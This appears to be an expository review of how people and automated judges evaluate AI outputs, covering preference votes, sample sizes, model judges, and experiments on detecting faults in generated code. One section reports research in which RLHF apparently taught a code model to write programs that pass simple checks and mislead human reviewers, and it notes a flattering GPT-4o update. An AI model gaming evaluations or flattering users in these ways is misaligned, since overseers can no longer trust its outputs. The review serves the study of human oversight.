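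A computer then finds the scores that fit the votes best. Because only the differences between scores matter, the model can predict comparisons that nobody has made. If 60% of voters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. The predicted odds for A over C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, which means about 69% of voters would prefer A.

The Bradley–Terry model works badly when a group's preferences form a cycle. Suppose three guests are choosing between linen, cotton and wool suits. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers cotton, then wool, then linen, and the third prefers wool, then linen, then cotton. Linen beats cotton, cotton beats wool, and wool beats linen, each by two votes to one. The model gives all three suits the same score, even though every guest has a clear favourite.

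An even split can likewise mean that voters see no difference, or that half of them love one design and half love the other. The share of ties can help distinguish the two. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) looked at Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of anonymous chatbots. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the typical tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% where the decisive votes split between 40:60 and 60:40. Voters called more ties when two chatbots were close, but most still chose one of them.

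### How many votes it takes

Suppose a designer wants to know whether people really prefer a new page layout to the old one, and the true preference is 55 to 45. Lee uses a standard formula for the number of decisive votes needed to tell such a preference from an even split:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / 4δ²

Here δ is the distance from an even split, in this case 0.05. The number z₁ depends on how often the designer is willing to see a preference where none exists. It is 1.96 for the usual limit of 5%, counting errors in both directions. The number z₂ depends on the power of the test, which is how often the designer wants to detect a real preference. It is 0.84 for 80% power. The result is 2.8² / 0.01, or about 780 votes.

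With that many votes, an evenly divided public would give either layout between 46.5% and 53.5% of the votes about 95 times in 100, so the designer declares a winner only if the result falls outside that range. If 55% of the public prefers one layout, its share of the votes will exceed 53.5% about four times in five. With only 100 votes, the designer would miss the same preference more than four times in five.

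| True preference | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 to 40 | 200 | 260 |
| 55 to 45 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52 to 48 | 4,900 | 6,600 |

Halving the margin between two designs quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it, so a small test with no clear winner doesn't show that the designs are equally good.

Close contests are fairly common. In Lee's Chatbot Arena data, six of the 34 well-sampled pairs (17.6%) were within ten points of an even split. So were 14.2% of the 5,016 comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of votes on AI-generated images, and 41% of the pairs in a collection of votes on running programs. The image figure is rough because some comparisons had as few as ten votes, and an evenly matched pair with only ten votes will split more unevenly than 60:40 about a third of the time.

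Lee recommends a fixed set of tasks when the budget for votes is small, because preferences vary less from task to task in such a set. For pairs of chatbots that appeared both in Chatbot Arena and in a fixed set called MT-Bench, the variation was about 1.5 times as large in the Arena. Lee also says that fixed tasks produce wider margins, but not all the figures support this. The median margin was 28.5 points from an even split in MT-Bench and 32.1 in the Arena.

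The formula assumes votes are independent, and more votes can't remove a bias they share. If the new layout always appears on the left and people slightly favour whatever is on the left, a larger test will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

A vote that correctly identifies the more popular design may still be of little use to one person. If 55% of people prefer a design, someone who picks it because it won has a 45% chance of liking the other one more. The vote is useful to a company that must show everybody the same page, but the wedding guest can look at both suits and choose the one they prefer.

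### Models in place of human raters

Because hundreds of human votes are expensive, some researchers now ask a model to do the judging. *Autonomous Fashion Outfit Composition via Unified Aesthetic Foresight Model* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used both people and a model to judge a system that builds outfits from a catalogue. In a blind vote, people preferred the system's outfits 46% of the time, against 28% for a method using Google's Gemini and 26% for an older system. The model judge, also a version of Gemini, ranked the three in the same order, scoring them 3.57, 3.28 and 3.18 out of 5.

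The same judge gave outfits assembled by people a score of 3.55, the same as the new system's. The reported votes can't confirm that the two are equal, because they compare only the three automated methods. Despite the equal scores, a simple count suggests that the human outfits were better in at least one respect. The system repeated a category of garment, such as two pairs of shoes, nearly three times as often as people did (5.7% against 2.0%).

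Other automatic scores compare an output with a reference. In *Grounding Free-Form Instructions for Fashion Complementary Image Generation* (2026), Attimonelli, Pomo and colleagues trained a system to draw a garment that goes with another, and measured how closely the drawing resembled the garment in the original pair. When the instruction was vague, such as a request for jeans, the system often drew a garment that differed from the original but still went well with the top. A score based on resemblance counts this as an error even though a shopper might be happy with it, so it helps that the researchers also asked people to judge the results.

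In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a single language model, with no human judges, to score designs. They wrote a brief for each of 403 award-winning posters, books, packages and other designs, leaving the appearance open, and six image generators each produced a design from every brief. The language model, which had also helped to prepare the briefs, scored the new designs and the originals on five qualities without being told which were which.

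One generator, ArtArk, scored higher on average than the award winners, by 79.6 to 78.3 out of 100 on posters and by 80.7 to 80.3 on the other designs. On posters, it beat the original 57 times, lost 35 times and tied 8 times. On the other designs, it won 148 times and lost 141 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result also depends on how much originality counts. All six generators scored below the award winners for originality, which made up 30% of the total. If its weight rises above about 36%, ArtArk loses its lead on designs other than posters, and above about 43% it loses its lead on posters too. Choosing the weight requires a judgement about what design is for, which no one can make from the images alone.

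More oddly, the judge rated all six generators above the award winners for the visual organisation of posters. The juries may have forgiven some untidiness when the idea was good, or the judge may have marked deliberate disorder as a fault despite instructions not to.

A panel of designers could help decide between these explanations. Chen and colleagues mention Teresa Amabile's established method for assessing creativity, in which people who know the field judge the work independently. They chose a model to judge the designs instead because designers' judgements are subjective and expensive, and because fixed instructions are easier for others to reuse. An independent panel would be especially useful because they publish the benchmark under the account name ArtArk-AI, which matches the winning generator's name.

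Using models as judges also tends to hide how much people disagree. When Wardatzky and colleagues had 14 language models rate film explanations, the models' ratings varied much less than people's did. The models' average ratings were close to people's for four of the five kinds of explanation. But models and people shared some weaknesses. Both gave higher ratings to longer and harder texts, and neither reliably noticed invented content, so replacing people with a model here would save money but not catch the invented content that people missed.

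### Faults in a design that looks good

Only the wedding guest can say whether they like the suit, however other people vote. The person who commissions a web page can likewise say whether they like its colours, but some faults, such as being hard for other people to use, are matters of fact and don't depend on that person's taste.

Contrast is an example that a program can check. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for making web pages usable by people with disabilities, define the contrast between two colours as

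(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. For ordinary text, the usual requirement is at least 4.5. A fashionable mid-grey with a luminance of 0.32 on a white background reaches only 1.05 / 0.37, or about 2.8. A voter with good eyesight and a bright screen may find it elegant, while somebody with poor sight may be unable to read it.

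Other faults don't appear in the picture. A generated design for a to-do app usually shows a few neatly worded tasks. It may not show what the user sees before adding the first task, while the list is loading, or after the connection fails. Designers call these the states of a page, and a missing one is easy to overlook because there is nothing on the screen to criticise. A screenshot also can't show whether someone can reach the "add" button with a keyboard, or how a screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind users, will announce it.

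A vote can fail to reveal such a fault even when everybody votes honestly after using the page. Suppose one user in 20 cannot submit a form on the new page and votes against it, while the rest prefer it by 60 to 40. The new page wins with 57% of the vote (0.95 × 0.6), but its owner loses customers who can't submit the form. If people vote on screenshots, even those users may vote for the new page.

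A first impression of a design can persist after people use it. In *What is Beautiful is Usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) had people use a simulated cash machine and varied how attractive it looked and how well it worked. Afterward, participants rated the more attractive versions as easier to use. How well the machine worked had no such effect. Asking users whether a page is easy to use may therefore partly measure how much they like its looks, so counting how many of them finish a task is safer.

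Experts are better than novices at finding usability problems, an advantage they lack in matters of taste. In *Finding Usability Problems through Heuristic Evaluation* (1992), Nielsen had people inspect a telephone banking service for breaches of general design principles. Working alone, people without usability training found 22% of the known problems on average, usability specialists found 41%, and specialists who also knew that kind of service found 60%. Even the best-qualified inspectors missed two problems in five, which is a good reason to use several. The service used a spoken menu, so the percentages may not apply to screens.

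Nielsen also found that missing elements were harder to notice than other problems when people inspected a paper prototype. In a running system, missing elements were as easy to find as other problems, perhaps because a person who needs a missing button gets stuck.

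## Experiments: how well people judge generated code

### Beginners reading short functions

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course. Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160. In each, they first read a description of a short function and predicted the output it should give for three inputs. Then they read Python code for the same problem and predicted what that code would actually return. The code came from Code Llama, one of the strongest public code models in mid-2024. To pass either part, a student had to get all three outputs right.

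The students passed the description part in 95 tasks (59%) but the code part in only 52 (32.5%). Even when they understood the description, they failed the code part 58% of the time.

Half of the tasks used faulty code, and students did significantly worse on those. One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, so "cat" and "dog" should become "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it returned "dog" and "cat". A student who assumes the code works will answer "god" and "tac" without following the last step.

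Twenty-nine of the 32 students mistakenly gave the same output for the code as for the description at least once when the code did something else. Zi and colleagues think the students trusted the code too much, although the instructions had warned them that it might contain bugs. Some students may instead have been unable to follow the code and guessed from the description.

The same habit would have helped on correct code, where a student who understood the description could pass without reading the code. The 32.5% may therefore overstate how much of the code they understood. It also doesn't measure how often they detected errors, because predicting the exact output is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Half of the students said they had seen code they thought was wrong but whose output they couldn't work out.

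Part of the difficulty was that eighteen students came across Python features they didn't know, such as `word[::-1]`, a compact way to reverse a word. An experienced programmer would recognise it at once, so the pass rate is weak evidence of how well professionals would do.

### Code people wrote, generated or had never seen

People who have just asked an AI for a program know more about it than these students did, because they have described the problem, read some of the answers and perhaps fixed a few errors. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how much this knowledge helps. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew some Java.

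Each participant worked with three small problems: removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They solved one problem themselves, solved another with a chat assistant based on Qwen3-32B, which the researchers ran on their own computers, and only read the description of the third. The researchers rotated the problems across participants so that each was used in all three ways.

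The researchers then planted faults in the code, for example by changing a plus to a minus or shifting a number by one. Each participant looked for four faults in the program they had written, four in the one they had generated, and five in a ready-made solution to the third problem. They could not run the code, and nobody had told them about this test beforehand.

| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
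|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marked lines that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Only the time per fault was tested for significance. The time estimates come from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and tasks. Participants needed about 22% less time per fault in their own code than in generated code, but the plausible range is 1% to 38%, so the true gap could be tiny. The evidence for a difference between generated and unseen code is much stronger. The shares of faults found follow the same order, but they are plain averages, and the gap between 88.5% and 80% is about one fault for every three participants.

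Memory accounts for some of the advantage. Participants said they had remembered the original line for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code and 34.3% of those they found in generated code. Memory would not help with an AI's own mistake, because the mistake is in the code from the start and there is no correct version to remember. The 80% is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many of an AI's own mistakes people would catch.

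The assistant saved much more time than the extra checking took. Participants took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a solution themselves and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant. They then spent 30 seconds longer looking for faults in the generated code. This comparison leaves out any time later spent dealing with the faults they missed, and a single method is much easier to review than a large program. By contrast, practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) say engineers spend more time reviewing generated code than writing code by hand. Those are opinions rather than timings, but they concern real projects.

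Participants who kept more of the assistant's code, and those who pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find faults. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the copying may not have caused the slower search, because weaker programmers may be more inclined to copy and paste. Ten participants, including one who said "tests pass, zap, done," admitted to checking the generated code only superficially.

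Results from related experiments are mixed. According to Oertel and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin found that developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar library scored lower on a later quiz, while Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference between people who worked with AI and those who worked without it. Coding agents may reduce understanding more than chatbots do. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues with 54 students, those who built a website with an agent knew substantially less about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

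### Planted faults are easier to repair

Researchers who plant faults know exactly what there is to find, but those faults may not resemble the ones an AI makes. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) compared planted faults with an AI's own in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. They analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students. In each session, a student worked on one of five problems with an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini.

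Whenever the assistant wrote code, the platform ran it against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug. If it passed, the platform had the same model insert a small fault and checked that the new version failed the tests. For instance, the altered version of a program that counted negative numbers counted each one twice. Students could correct the code by hand or send the assistant a new prompt.

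When the first faulty program in a session had a planted bug, students fixed it with their next move about 90% of the time, compared with 51% for natural bugs. The gap remains among students who edited the code by hand, at 92% against 63%. The typical fix changed four characters for a planted bug and 24 for a natural one.

Problem difficulty could explain some of the difference, because harder problems produced more natural bugs, but the gap also appeared within each of the four problems with enough data to test. A more likely reason is that a planted fault always sits in an otherwise finished program, whereas a natural bug often comes from a misunderstanding of the request, so there may be no single wrong line to find. After natural bugs, students' new prompts often added missing requirements or specified the function's inputs and outputs.

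The students were repairing code they already knew was faulty, so none of these percentages is a detection rate. They knew the assistant was likely to make mistakes, and the platform showed them which test had failed. Still, the comparison suggests that experiments with planted faults, including the one by Oertel and colleagues, may make people look better at finding an AI's mistakes than they are.

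### What an "AI-written" label changes

People may judge code differently if they believe an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used only code that people had written, to separate the effect of that belief from the quality of the code. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device tracked their eyes. Some passages carried a label saying that a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, had generated them, along with the supposed prompt. Other participants saw the same passages without the label.

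The participants looked at labelled passages for longer. For one complex 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. On very short passages it made little difference.

Participants spent longer looking when the code was labelled as AI-generated, and many said they had read it more thoroughly, but the label had no clear effect on how far their eyes jumped as they read. These jumps are short when people read closely and longer when they skim. Participants may have spent some of the extra time on the prompt, since 14 of them used it in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of what the code did.

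Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic, but they did not count how many of the faults participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped participants find more of them.

In an earlier eye-tracking study, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a label presented a change as machine-generated. In another, Tang and colleagues studied developers checking and repairing code from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Developers who knew that an AI had written the code searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments. These experiments record where people direct their effort, but more effort could make their judgements better or only slower.

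A label can also change which code people choose. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant considered four real security holes in Java projects, such as one that let a specially made image file send a program into an endless loop. For each hole, they chose between two patches (proposed fixes), one from GPT-4o and the other from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

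After each choice, the researchers falsely said that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, then let the participant choose again. Participants switched in 12 of 186 cases (6%) when told that a human had written their chosen patch, and in 32 of 186 (17%) when told that an AI had. The difference is statistically significant, but most participants kept their choice either way. In more than 70% of the explanations for their final choice, they did not mention who had written the patches.

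The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each attribution. This doesn't show that experience removes the bias, because the sample is so small that the result is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 24%. That range includes the students' rate of 19% for patches attributed to an AI.

All the patches had passed the relevant tests and a manual review, so the experiment measures preference rather than accuracy. The results suggest that people prefer patches they think they understand. Each extra point, on a five-point scale, in how well participants said they understood a patch's fix multiplied the odds of their choosing it by about 2.5. Believing that the patch preserved the program's existing behavior had a roughly equal effect. Choosing the patch one understands is sensible when both are sound, but it risks selecting a wrong patch because it is clearer.

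### Training a model on approval

A model's training can also affect how easily people recognise its mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can reward the model for giving answers of that kind, even if it has no intention to deceive.

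Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on programs and on questions about long stories. For the programs, they recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Each student had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem, and could run it on their own test cases. The programs came from a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B either before or after the extra training, and the students did not know which.

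After the training, the share of programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of students' verdicts that were wrong rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the share of programs that students accepted rose by 18.3 points.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to use them directly in training for the programming task, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. The reward agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

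The trained model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed the simple tests, contained fewer of the common errors people look for, and were harder to read. The result therefore concerns training that rewards the same quick checks people later rely on. A person who wrote more demanding tests might have been fooled less often.

On the story questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes for each answer. Training the model increased their error rate from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiments' code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that the model usually could not have worked out the answer. The model that scored its answers did not see the story at all. The model being trained therefore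 had no way to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by sounding convincing.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the story settings with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward by being less truthful. When they used the newer model with shortened stories and again hid them from the scoring model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The original paper's first author replied that the scoring model was meant to have limited information, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

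The same problem affects the programming result, but less. The software cut short about a third of the task descriptions. It also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human judgements. The rise in errors that Wen and colleagues measured among the ten students is therefore still evidence, but the size of the effect in ordinary training is uncertain.

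*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a prominent case that has since occurred outside the laboratory, an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model answered, "That's incredibly powerful." Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products, though they think ratings from paid annotators may work differently. Flattery is easier to notice than a hidden fault in a program, so the case supports the general worry but doesn't show how often the problem affects code.

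### When faults are rare

As models improve and faults become rarer, people may get worse at noticing the ones that remain. In research on people who monitor machines, summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people detected a signal less often as it became rarer and the longer they watched for it. They also checked an automated system less as it became more reliable. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed this complacency to people paying less attention to whatever the machine is handling.

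Detection can also fall without any loss of attention. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, separates a person's ability to tell faulty programs from sound ones from the amount of suspicion they need before they reject one. Suppose that every program leaves the reader with some level of suspicion. For sound programs these levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and for faulty programs the same curve sits k units higher. If a share p of programs is faulty, a reader who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject a program when suspicion exceeds the average for sound programs by more than

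k/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / k

With k = 2, the best threshold gives these results:

| Share of programs with faults | Threshold | Detection rate | False rejections, as a share of sound programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 17% | 0.2% |

The reader is equally skilled and attentive in every row. When faults are rare, most suspicions are false alarms, so it makes sense to ignore the weaker ones, but the reader then misses most of the real faults. The calculation treats a missed fault and a false rejection as equally bad. If missing a fault is 49 times as bad, the best threshold at a fault rate of 2% returns to 1.0 and the detection rate to 84%. A person checking a payment system should therefore stay suspicious even when the model is nearly always right, although this means rejecting many sound programs.

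None of the experiments on generated code described here varied the share of faulty programs and compared detection rates, so they don't show how strongly the rarity of faults affects people who check code. In most of them, faults were far more common than they would be with a good model.

| Experiment | People judging | Source of the code | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues | 32 beginners | Code Llama | Half |
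| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academic staff and developers | Participants, Qwen3-32B, ready-made solutions | All |
| Pădurean and colleagues | 917 students | GPT-4o-mini | More than 90% |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | People | All files |
| Iannone and colleagues | 79 students, 14 professionals | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None known |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 students | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | About two-thirds |

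Participants looking for planted faults also know there is something to find, while someone whose assistant has delivered 50 working programs in a row has no such reason to keep looking. Detection rates from these experiments are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often people catch faults in everyday use of a reliable model.

### From short exercises to whole programs

The programs in these experiments were short. Oertel and colleagues' participants spent about two and a half minutes looking for faults in one generated method. At that pace, checking a program with 500 methods would take about 21 hours, without covering faults in how the methods work together. However, developers at work often know the surrounding project, which may help them notice that a change doesn't belong. Such knowledge is of little use with the small, self-contained pieces of code in the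 experiments.

Experiments with planted faults also tend to test whether people notice incorrect lines, such as those with a changed operator or number. But an AI can also leave out a requirement. A to-do app that never saves its tasks might have no incorrect line, so a reader would have to notice that the code for saving is missing. Nielsen's inspectors found missing elements especially hard to notice in a paper prototype, and readers of code may have the same trouble.

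Most of the participants were students, but professionals would not necessarily do better just because they have worked longer. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants took about 37% less time per fault for each extra point of self-rated programming ability on a five-point scale. After controlling for ability, those with more years of professional experience searched slightly more slowly.

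Participants' motivation varies too. Iannone and colleagues asked simple questions about each patch, such as how many methods the resulting code contained, and removed 26 of 119 otherwise usable responses because the participants had failed at least five of the eight questions. That makes sense in a study of how people choose between patches. But some people outside experiments also barely look at the code, so excluding such participants makes reviewers in general seem more careful than they are.

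All the models were much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to see. Oertel and colleagues suggest that people using a stronger model would have less to correct and so would learn less about the code, but that the code might also be closer to what they expected and therefore easier to understand.

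## Experiments: comments, summaries and critiques as aids

In most experiments on generated code, people have only the code and a description of the task. Evaluation aids add material to help them judge the output. Comments and summaries restate what an output does, explanations give reasons to accept it, and critiques give reasons to reject it. Other aids point to evidence, such as a passage in a source or a doubtful line of code.

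### Judging a one-line check

Reading a whole program is slow, so some researchers want people to review something much shorter, such as an assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. A postcondition is an assertion about the result of a function. If a language model writes a postcondition and a person confirms that it matches what they want, the computer can check each result against it, and the person doesn't have to read the function. Someone still has to judge the postcondition correctly, as with the formal statement of the Kepler conjecture.

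Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well programmers do this. Their opening example is a function called `has_close_elements`. It takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. A model might propose a postcondition equivalent to this one, where `ret` is the value that the function returned:

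```
if ret:
    assert any(i != j and abs(i - j) < threshold
               for i in numbers for j in numbers)
```

In words, if the function returned True, the list must contain two different numbers less than the threshold apart. This has two faults, although it sounds right.

First, the assertion is incomplete. It checks nothing when the function returns False, so a broken function that always returns False would pass.

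The second fault makes the assertion wrong. The check `i != j` is meant to stop the assertion from comparing a number with itself, but it compares values rather than positions in the list. For the list 1, 5, 5 and a threshold of 0.5, the function should return True because the two fives are zero apart. The assertion skips them because they are equal, finds no other close pair, and raises an error even though True is correct.

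Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge ten assertions each. Participants also saw the function and its description, and were told to assume that the function worked. The researchers used 26 functions, each with a correct and an incorrect assertion, and balanced the two kinds. An assertion was incorrect if it would raise an error over some valid result, as in the second fault above. An assertion that was only incomplete counted as correct, and participants rated completeness separately.

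The participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Years of experience, skill in Python and practice in writing assertions did not predict who did better.

The participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They did better than guessing, which would have led them to accept both kinds equally often, but the two kinds must have looked much alike to them. In the signal detection model, these rates correspond to a k of about 0.6, far below the value of 2 used earlier to show what happens when faults are rare.

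Kaufman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between 74% and 49%. People may lean towards accepting what an AI suggests, or finding a fault may take more thought than confirming that there is none. The leaning seems to have had little effect on overall accuracy. Under the signal detection model with k at 0.6, a reader with no leaning would judge about 62% of an evenly mixed set correctly, and these participants managed about 61%. More suspicion alone would mostly have replaced missed faults with false rejections.

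Participants spent longer on the incorrect assertions they caught (123 seconds on average) than on those they accepted (97 seconds).

The averages also hide large differences between assertions. For `has_close_elements`, 77% of participants recognised the correct assertion as correct, and 18% recognised the incorrect one as incorrect. For a function that matches parentheses, the figures were 18% and 82%.

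A user of a good model would meet far fewer incorrect assertions than these participants did. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 assertions are correct, and that a reviewer judges them at the rates Kaufman and colleagues found:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 correct assertions | 665 | 235 |
| 100 incorrect assertions | 51 | 49 |

About 93% of the accepted assertions are correct, compared with 90% before the review, but so are about 83% of the rejected ones. Reviewers reject half of the incorrect assertions but also a quarter of the correct ones, and a programmer who tries to repair a correct assertion may break it. This calculation applies the study's rates to a different mix of correct and incorrect assertions. People who rarely see a fault would probably reject fewer assertions of both kinds.

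### What a comment adds to it

Language models usually supply comments with their code, and Kaufman and colleagues varied these too. One function returned the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. An exact comment on its correct assertion stated every condition the assertion checked. An under-specified comment left out the ban on duplicates, and an over-specified one added the condition that each element appear exactly once in both lists. An incorrect comment both added and omitted conditions. Some assertions had no comment at all.

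Kaufman and colleagues found no significant improvement from comments, even exact ones, although they had preregistered a prediction that comments would help. Under-specified comments lowered the odds of a correct judgement by about 42% compared with exact ones. Participants judged 54.3% of the assertions correctly with an under-specified comment and 62.7% with no comment, yet they were more confident with the comment (4.25 against 3.99).

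The evidence that confidence rose is stronger than the evidence that accuracy fell, since the fall in accuracy could be a chance result among several comparisons. The experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit, such as a gain of five percentage points, because each kind of comment accompanied only about 145 usable judgements.

Comments slowed participants down, from about 94 seconds without a comment to 115 with an exact one. There is no evidence that the extra time improved their judgements, either here or in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, where people spent longer on labelled code.

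To find out how people reach these judgements, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer read the English first and then used the code to confirm it. Many compared the description with the assertion clause by clause. This works well when a requirement is missing, and one programmer noticed at once that an assertion had no check for whole numbers. It works less well when a clause like `i != j` is present and looks like what the reader expects.

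An exact comment may not help with that clause either. It might say that two numbers "with different values" must be close together, and a hurried reader could take this to mean any two entries in the list.

A counterexample, such as the list with two fives, would prove an assertion incorrect. When the programmers judged an assertion incorrect, they had worked through such an example in 18 of 29 cases, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 cases and got 7 of them wrong, which accounts for most of their 11 errors.

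GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the assertions, each about a single short function. Current models write better ones. Kaufman and colleagues argue that their results should still apply because the study tested people rather than models, but this holds only if the remaining faults are as hard to see as those in the study.

### Restating code in steps that people can edit

A restatement can be more useful if people can act on it. The spreadsheet tool mentioned earlier, from *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), restates generated code as steps that users can edit without ever seeing the code.

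One participant asked how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won. The generated code counted the games played in New Orleans, regardless of who won. The answer alone would have looked plausible, but the steps showed that the tool had selected rows by the "Host City" column. The participant changed the first step to select rows where the New Orleans Saints had won.

This tool derives its steps from the code by fixed rules, as Terry and colleagues point out, so the steps can't leave out a condition the way a model's comment can. They can still be hard to understand, but they describe the code that will run.

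Liu and colleagues tested the tool with 24 people. Half used the editable steps and half a version with general advice on how to word requests. People with the steps came to understand better what the tool could do and how to ask for it. They took about 33 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the other group, and needed no fewer attempts, but neither difference was statistically significant.

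Everybody eventually solved all three tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the steps would stop people from accepting a wrong answer. The Super Bowl example is good evidence that a restatement can expose a misunderstood request, but it doesn't show how often people would notice the misunderstanding. Kaufman and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that they would.

Later work extends the approach beyond spreadsheets. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) describes a system in which the user first approves a readable account of what a program means, with links to the prompt and the code, and the system then verifies the code against that account. The user reads English instead of code, so the outcome depends on whether they notice errors or omissions in the English. According to *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*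 (2025), plain-language versions of code help people with little programming experience most when they explain jargon and show what happens as the code runs.

An ordinary generated explanation has no fixed link to the code it describes. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) found that some researchers judged generated code by reading the model's explanation of it. The paper calls this circular, because a model that misinterprets the request may repeat the error in its explanation.

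*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) reviewed 31 papers on using AI to understand code and found that the assistants often gave inaccurate or unclear explanations. It also cites an experiment in which assistants greatly reduced the time people spent on complex programming tasks but did not improve their understanding of the code.

### Explanations that people can check

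Explanations of an AI's advice had a poor record before language models became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied people who worked on three kinds of task with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

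Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the risk of being wrong. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people won't bother, and the explanation won't reduce their overreliance.

Five studies with 731 people tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

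On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the hardest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance. Solving a maze that size alone takes much more work than checking whether a drawn line crosses a wall.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Another group got the same kind of route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation, because they had to trace the directions through the maze themselves. None of the 15 people who saw a route that turned blue after it crossed a wall accepted a wrong answer.

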